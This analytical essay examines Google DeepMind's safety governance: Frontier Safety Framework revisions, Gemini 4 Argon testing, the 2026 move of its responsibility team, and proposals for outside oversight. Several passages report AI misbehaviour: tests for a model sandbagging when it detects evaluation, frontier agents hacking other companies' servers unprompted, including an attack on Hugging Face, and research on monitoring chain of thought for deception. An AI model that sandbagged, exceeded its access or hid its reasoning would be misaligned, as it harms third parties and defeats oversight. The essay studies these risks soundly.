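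Google recommends stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities, using a scale from the American research organisation RAND. For the three kinds of misuse, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends Security Level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, but says the whole field would have to adopt this.

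When Google judges the risk of misuse, it may also consider what other companies have released. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release probably adds little danger. This reasoning makes sense for any single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard, which is the competitive pressure Dafoe describes.

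### What changed between versions

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 May 2024, lists Dafoe first among the leaders, ahead of Helen King, Hassabis and Legg. It covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research and autonomy. A model would reach the autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself.

Under the first version, Google aimed to test a model after every three months of fine-tuning and each time its "effective compute" grew sixfold. Effective compute combines model size, data, better algorithms and computing power in one measure, and a sixfold rise means a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. The tests had to give a warning at least one testing interval before the model reached a CCL.

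Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025, and Dafoe again helped lead the work. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) expanded its coverage from biosecurity to all CBRN threats and required a safety case before general release of any model that had reached a misuse CCL. It dropped autonomy as a separate subject and added an exploratory section on models that might deliberately undermine human control. It included a warning that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

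Version 3.0, released on 22 September 2025, removed that warning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and extended safety case reviews from general releases to all external ones, and to large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. These changes strengthened the framework. Neither this version nor 3.1 lists its contributors, so Dafoe's part in them is not on record.

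Other changes made the rules harder to check. In version 1.0, Google's example of the first AI research threshold was a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress. In 2.0 the example was a doubling of overall AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 gives no number. The cyber threshold in 2.0 required a tenfold reduction in an attacker's costs, and 3.0 dropped that figure as well. Without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company can more easily reinterpret it. Google may have decided that the numbers gave a false impression of precision, since it is very hard to measure whether AI progress has doubled.

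### Testing Gemini

Dafoe also worked on the tests themselves, as a co-author of a 2025 study by Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues on how to evaluate the cyberattack abilities of AI. The researchers grouped more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks into seven typical patterns. They then looked for the stages that cost attackers the most, because AI help would make the biggest difference there. One set of tests from this work has eight challenges that measure four skills, according to *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a safety comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Starting from real attacks is sensible because a model can do well on security puzzles without being much use to a criminal.

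Google's delays in publishing its results have caused more trouble. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 but published a short model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, only in April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the transparency commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

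The company eventually published a fair amount, but people who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first weeks did not have even the short model card. In July 2025, an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated the company's account of the CBRN tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, and gave Anthropic's account of Claude 4 Opus a higher rating. DeepSeek had published no such tests for its R1 model.

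A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL, and Google kept its protections in place, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary of Google's document. Under the framework, an alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan but doesn't require a safety case, because the model is still below the CCL. The judgement that a model is below the CCL therefore matters at least as much as any later review, and Google makes that judgement itself.

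Google published much more about Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers CBRN threats, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It includes independent outside testing for each kind of misuse. In the CBRN tests, staff also considered whether the model could tell it was being tested and performed badly on purpose. Google found that the model was automating some parts of AI research with humans still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process. If that is right, Argon is below the CCL for accelerating AI research.

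Google had already given Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Google's report is dated October, and the accompanying statement, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), came out on 13 October. Version 3.1 allows Google to skip the full assessment before a small release to trusted testers if an internal reviewer accepts the risk. This exception is reasonable, since security specialists may well find problems that Google's staff missed, but it means some outsiders can use a model before Google has finished testing it.

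### Who can approve a release

The four versions differ in how they deal with a model whose protections are not ready, and in who has to approve the company's response:

| Version | If protections are not ready | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Google pauses deployment or development, or adds other protocols | No body named |
| 2.0, February 2025 | The response plan "may involve" a pause | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", with three councils as examples |
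| 3.0, September 2025 | No explicit pause, but no external release without approval | "The appropriate governance function" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0 | "The appropriate governance function" |

The three councils in version 2.0 were DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, its AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. They would "review and approve" the response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. This is a stronger role than making recommendations, which is what DeepMind had described to the British government in 2023. But the words "such as" and "and/or" let Google choose which council to ask. Version 2.0 did not name the body that had to accept a safety case before release, though it was presumably one of the same three.

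The later wording is even more flexible. Google could move the decision from DeepMind's councils to executives elsewhere in the company without changing the framework's text. Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance, which refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews and to procedures for escalating problems, but does not name anyone.

A member of GovAI, the centre Dafoe founded, criticised this section in the Frontier Risk newsletter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new version overall, especially the TCLs and the tougher security standard, but asked who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. It also called the line between "significant" and "severe" CBRN harm unclear and the misalignment TCL vague, and noted that Google had not said when it would involve outside experts or what information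 they would get. Anthropic, by contrast, had promised outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

These problems are common across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading companies, including Google DeepMind, sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. An earlier comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Some of those criteria may be too strict for such a young field. Naming the person or council that can stop a release is a much easier requirement to meet, and Google had partly done so in version 2.0 of its framework.

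## The responsibility team moves to Google's policy and lobbying division, 2026

Google's Frontier Safety Framework does not specify who approves a risky release, so it matters a good deal who runs DeepMind and who its model testers report to. Google changed both within about a month in the summer of 2026.

### Hassabis hands over the laboratory

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as a senior vice president. He reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to Pichai and Hassabis's messages to staff, *The next chapter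 of our AI momentum*.

Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted to hand over daily operations so he could concentrate on the big picture. Press reports gave other reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the restructuring to delayed models and a string of departures. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist for AI, announced the same day that he was leaving to start a company. Both explanations may be true, since Hassabis could have wanted the new role while Pichai wanted faster results.

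Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that the news shocked DeepMind's London staff, who wondered whether it was a promotion or a demotion and how much influence Hassabis would keep. Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026) treated it as a shift of leadership from London to California.

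Hassabis had spent years trying to win DeepMind more autonomy from Google, and Dafoe had joined partly to strengthen leaders like him. He now serves Kavukcuoglu only as an adviser. Kavukcuoglu knows the review process, having co-written DeepMind's 2022 account of how it decided to release AlphaFold. He took over as Pichai was telling staff to "move fast and with clear purpose". Neither Pichai nor Hassabis said in their messages who would be responsible for safety.

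### The transfer and the staff's objections

Later in August, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that the AI responsibility team, about 90 people under Helen King, would move from DeepMind to global affairs, Google's central lobbying and public policy division. Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) added that the move was part of a wider reorganisation due in early September.

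The team tests Google's models for CBRN dangers and studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. The framework requires Google to assess CBRN risks, so someone must do that testing whichever division the team is in. The psychological research is less protected because the framework's threshold for harmful manipulation concerns severe harm in high-stakes settings. A chatbot could make many of its users lonelier or more dependent without coming close to that threshold.

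Staff had two main objections, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarised the Journal's report. They thought the move would compromise the independence of their research. They also feared losing access to the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to spot threats and even to know which questions to ask. Some were alarmed enough to ask for transfers to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

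King gave the team assurances about its remit, publications, computing power and staffing. Google's public reason was that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing them closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

Despite the objection about independence, leaving DeepMind may make the team more independent of the people who build the models it tests. Testers need that independence. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for getting Gemini models finished, so there is a case for testers who don't work for him. DeepMind had already accepted this principle for the Gemini tests that informed release decisions.

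But the team now belongs to global affairs, which has a different interest in the results. The division makes Google's case to governments, and a study that found chatbots were harming some of their users would give those governments a reason to regulate. Even without suppressing such a study, a manager can act on that interest by asking for another round of checks or suggesting a less awkward topic for next year. King's assurance on publication is therefore the most valuable of the four, and the easiest for outsiders to check, because they can see whether the team keeps publishing results that are inconvenient for Google.

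The objection about access is stronger. Suleyman had defended Ethics & Society in 2017 on much the same grounds. A tester who works alongside developers hears about a new training method long before it appears in a document, and can design a test for it in time. Formal procedures can replace some of this access, but they work best for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the staff were worried about dangers that nobody had.

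The refused transfers are harder to interpret. Google may simply have wanted to keep the team together, since letting the most worried people go could have left King without some of her best researchers. But people don't usually ask to change jobs just because their reporting line has changed, so those who asked presumably believed they could do the work properly only inside DeepMind.

Google was moving its testers away from its developers at a bad time, when other companies were finding out what their own tests had missed. In July, according to Blueprint for Free Speech, models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had hacked into other companies' servers without any human prompting them to. In the week of the transfer news, OpenAI published a technical report on the best known of these incidents, in which about 700 of its agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI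 models.

### What happened to earlier teams

In April 2024 Google had moved responsibility staff in the opposite direction, transferring the Responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind. Google explained in *Building for our AI future* that the teams were moving "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The staff made almost exactly the same argument in 2026.

The same announcement also gives some support for the 2026 move, because Google said in it that it had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, a central team that deals with abuse of Google's services, and was investing more in AI testing there. So by 2024 Google already had some of these people near the models and others in a central team, and in 2026 it moved many more of them to the centre. There is a reasonable case for this, because Gemini now runs in many Google products and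 a problem may first appear in one of them rather than in the laboratory. But working near other responsibility teams does not replace working near the models, which Google itself had said in 2024 was worth a reorganisation.

A more worrying case is Google's Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), which reviewed AI projects against the company's AI Principles. Google moved the team into global affairs in 2022 and later broke it up. Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported these changes and described fears among the staff. The team had about 30 people, led by Jen Gennai. Google transferred 90% of them to Trust and Safety, which was also part of global affairs, and left the other 10%, about three people, where they were.

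Nobody seems to have lost a job. Google spokesman Brian Gabriel presented the change as a sign of the company's commitment to responsible AI, but would not say how Google would handle the team's reviews in future. Some of Wired's sources inside the company had not heard either. Wired could not find out why Google made the change.

One case is limited evidence, and the people who went to Trust and Safety may have done more good there. But it shows how a company can weaken a review function without dismissing anyone or announcing that the reviews have stopped. King's promise on staffing would not have prevented this, since Google kept the staff and changed their work. RESIN needed a lasting commitment on its remit, and an assurance from King on that lasts only as long as her superiors in global affairs agree with her.

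### Since the September reorganisation

The best public evidence on the team's work since the move is the October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which shows that the reorganisation did not stop the testing. The report is less useful for judging the staff's fears, because Google's first outside partners had the model within weeks of the transfer, so much of the work probably dates from when the testers and developers were still in the same organisation. The next few models will be a better guide to whether those fears were justified.

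Google also kept technical safety researchers inside DeepMind. In September, two of them, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, were publishing on how to monitor models' reasoning. Keeping these researchers there limits the damage the transfer could do, at least to work on the danger that a model deceives its developers. It does less to protect the study of chatbots' effects on people.

It is not publicly known whether the Responsibility and Safety Council still meets. Of its two chairs, Ibrahim is now chief AI readiness officer, and King's team is part of global affairs. The council could continue under them or under new chairs, or Google could move its reviews to a body elsewhere, which the framework's loose wording on approval would allow. It is also unclear what Dafoe's role has been since the reorganisation, or where DeepMind's policy staff have gone.

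### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September 2026, soon after the transfer, Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its effects on society. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) lists Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika as its three directors and Legg as managing editor. Manyika, now Google's president of research, labs, technology and society, was one of the unpaid outside Fellows of Ethics & Society in 2017.

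Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reported that the directors wrote that society needed broad debate to reach a consensus on AGI, and that contributors would not always agree. In their launch essay, they named cyberattacks and biological risks as current concerns, and loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one. The DeepMind Institute published four other essays at its launch. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assessed eleven economic policies for managing disruption from AI, and Stephen Cave wrote about what sort of future people should want. The other two deal directly with governance.

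Hassabis proposed a standards body, led by the United States, to test the most capable models. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Google DeepMind launches an institute to broaden the discussion of general AI*, set out how it would work:

1. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.
2. The body would design its early tests together with the companies. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass.
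3. Once the tests had proved themselves, passing them could become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States.
4. If the situation became serious enough, governments or developers could tighten the system, possibly with a coordinated slowdown among the leading companies.

Hassabis's plan goes well beyond the Frontier Safety Framework, under which Google makes the final decision. At the plan's third stage, an outside body could keep a Google model off the American market. The weak point is the voluntary stage, which would last until someone decided the tests were good enough, and companies that helped design the tests would have a say in that decision.

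Hassabis's plan is also in slight tension with what Manyika told Curi at the launch, which was that he didn't know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis", because everybody will use the technology. Other countries could still adopt standards set by a body under American leadership, but China would have little reason to accept its verdicts.

Shah and Dragan wrote about chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which people can check for signs of deception. Some newer designs let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that nobody can read, and Shah and Dragan argued that developers do not have to accept this. One option is to limit how much sequential computation a model can do without leaving a readable trace. Another is to require developers to show that a less transparent model is just as easy to monitor. Either would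 constrain how all developers, including Google, design their models.

Legg, a DeepMind founder, told the Financial Times that abilities must not advance faster than safety controls. He thought a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down releases without pausing them was "worth considering". Six weeks earlier, Pichai had told the laboratory to accelerate.

The institute has a narrower remit than Ethics & Society had. Both set out to publish research on the social effects of AI, but the 2017 unit also funded outside work and tried to influence DeepMind's engineers. The institute calls itself a platform for ideas. Its pieces are "conversation starters" and do not represent Google's official view, so authors have some freedom to disagree with the company, and Google can publish Hassabis's proposal without committing itself to it.

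Ethics & Society and the institute are closer in independence than they might seem. Ethics & Society had outside Fellows who could speak freely, whereas senior figures from Google and DeepMind direct the institute and edit what it publishes. But the Fellows had no power over DeepMind, while Legg and Hassabis still have some and could act on the arguments the institute publishes if they came to believe them.

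### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, may provide an outside check on Google's safety work. Google signed it on 29 September 2026 with five other American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Pichai signed for Google, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026), committing it to internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by its board.

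The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the administration's AI task force met the companies in December and settled dates. Google has to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

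Google should be able to name the internal team easily, since several of its groups would qualify. But if it names King's team, the people who vouch for Google's safety to the White House will work in the same division as the staff who lobby it.

The auditor would be a bigger change. The citizens' jury that DeepMind funded in 2018 wanted external, independent audits, and an auditor that Google hires is external. How independent it is will depend on what it may see and whether it may publish findings against Google's wishes. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to established standards under legal duties. The AI auditors have to be in place by the end of December, before the January date for the standards on internal controls, so Google will choose its auditor before anyone has settled what the auditor should check.
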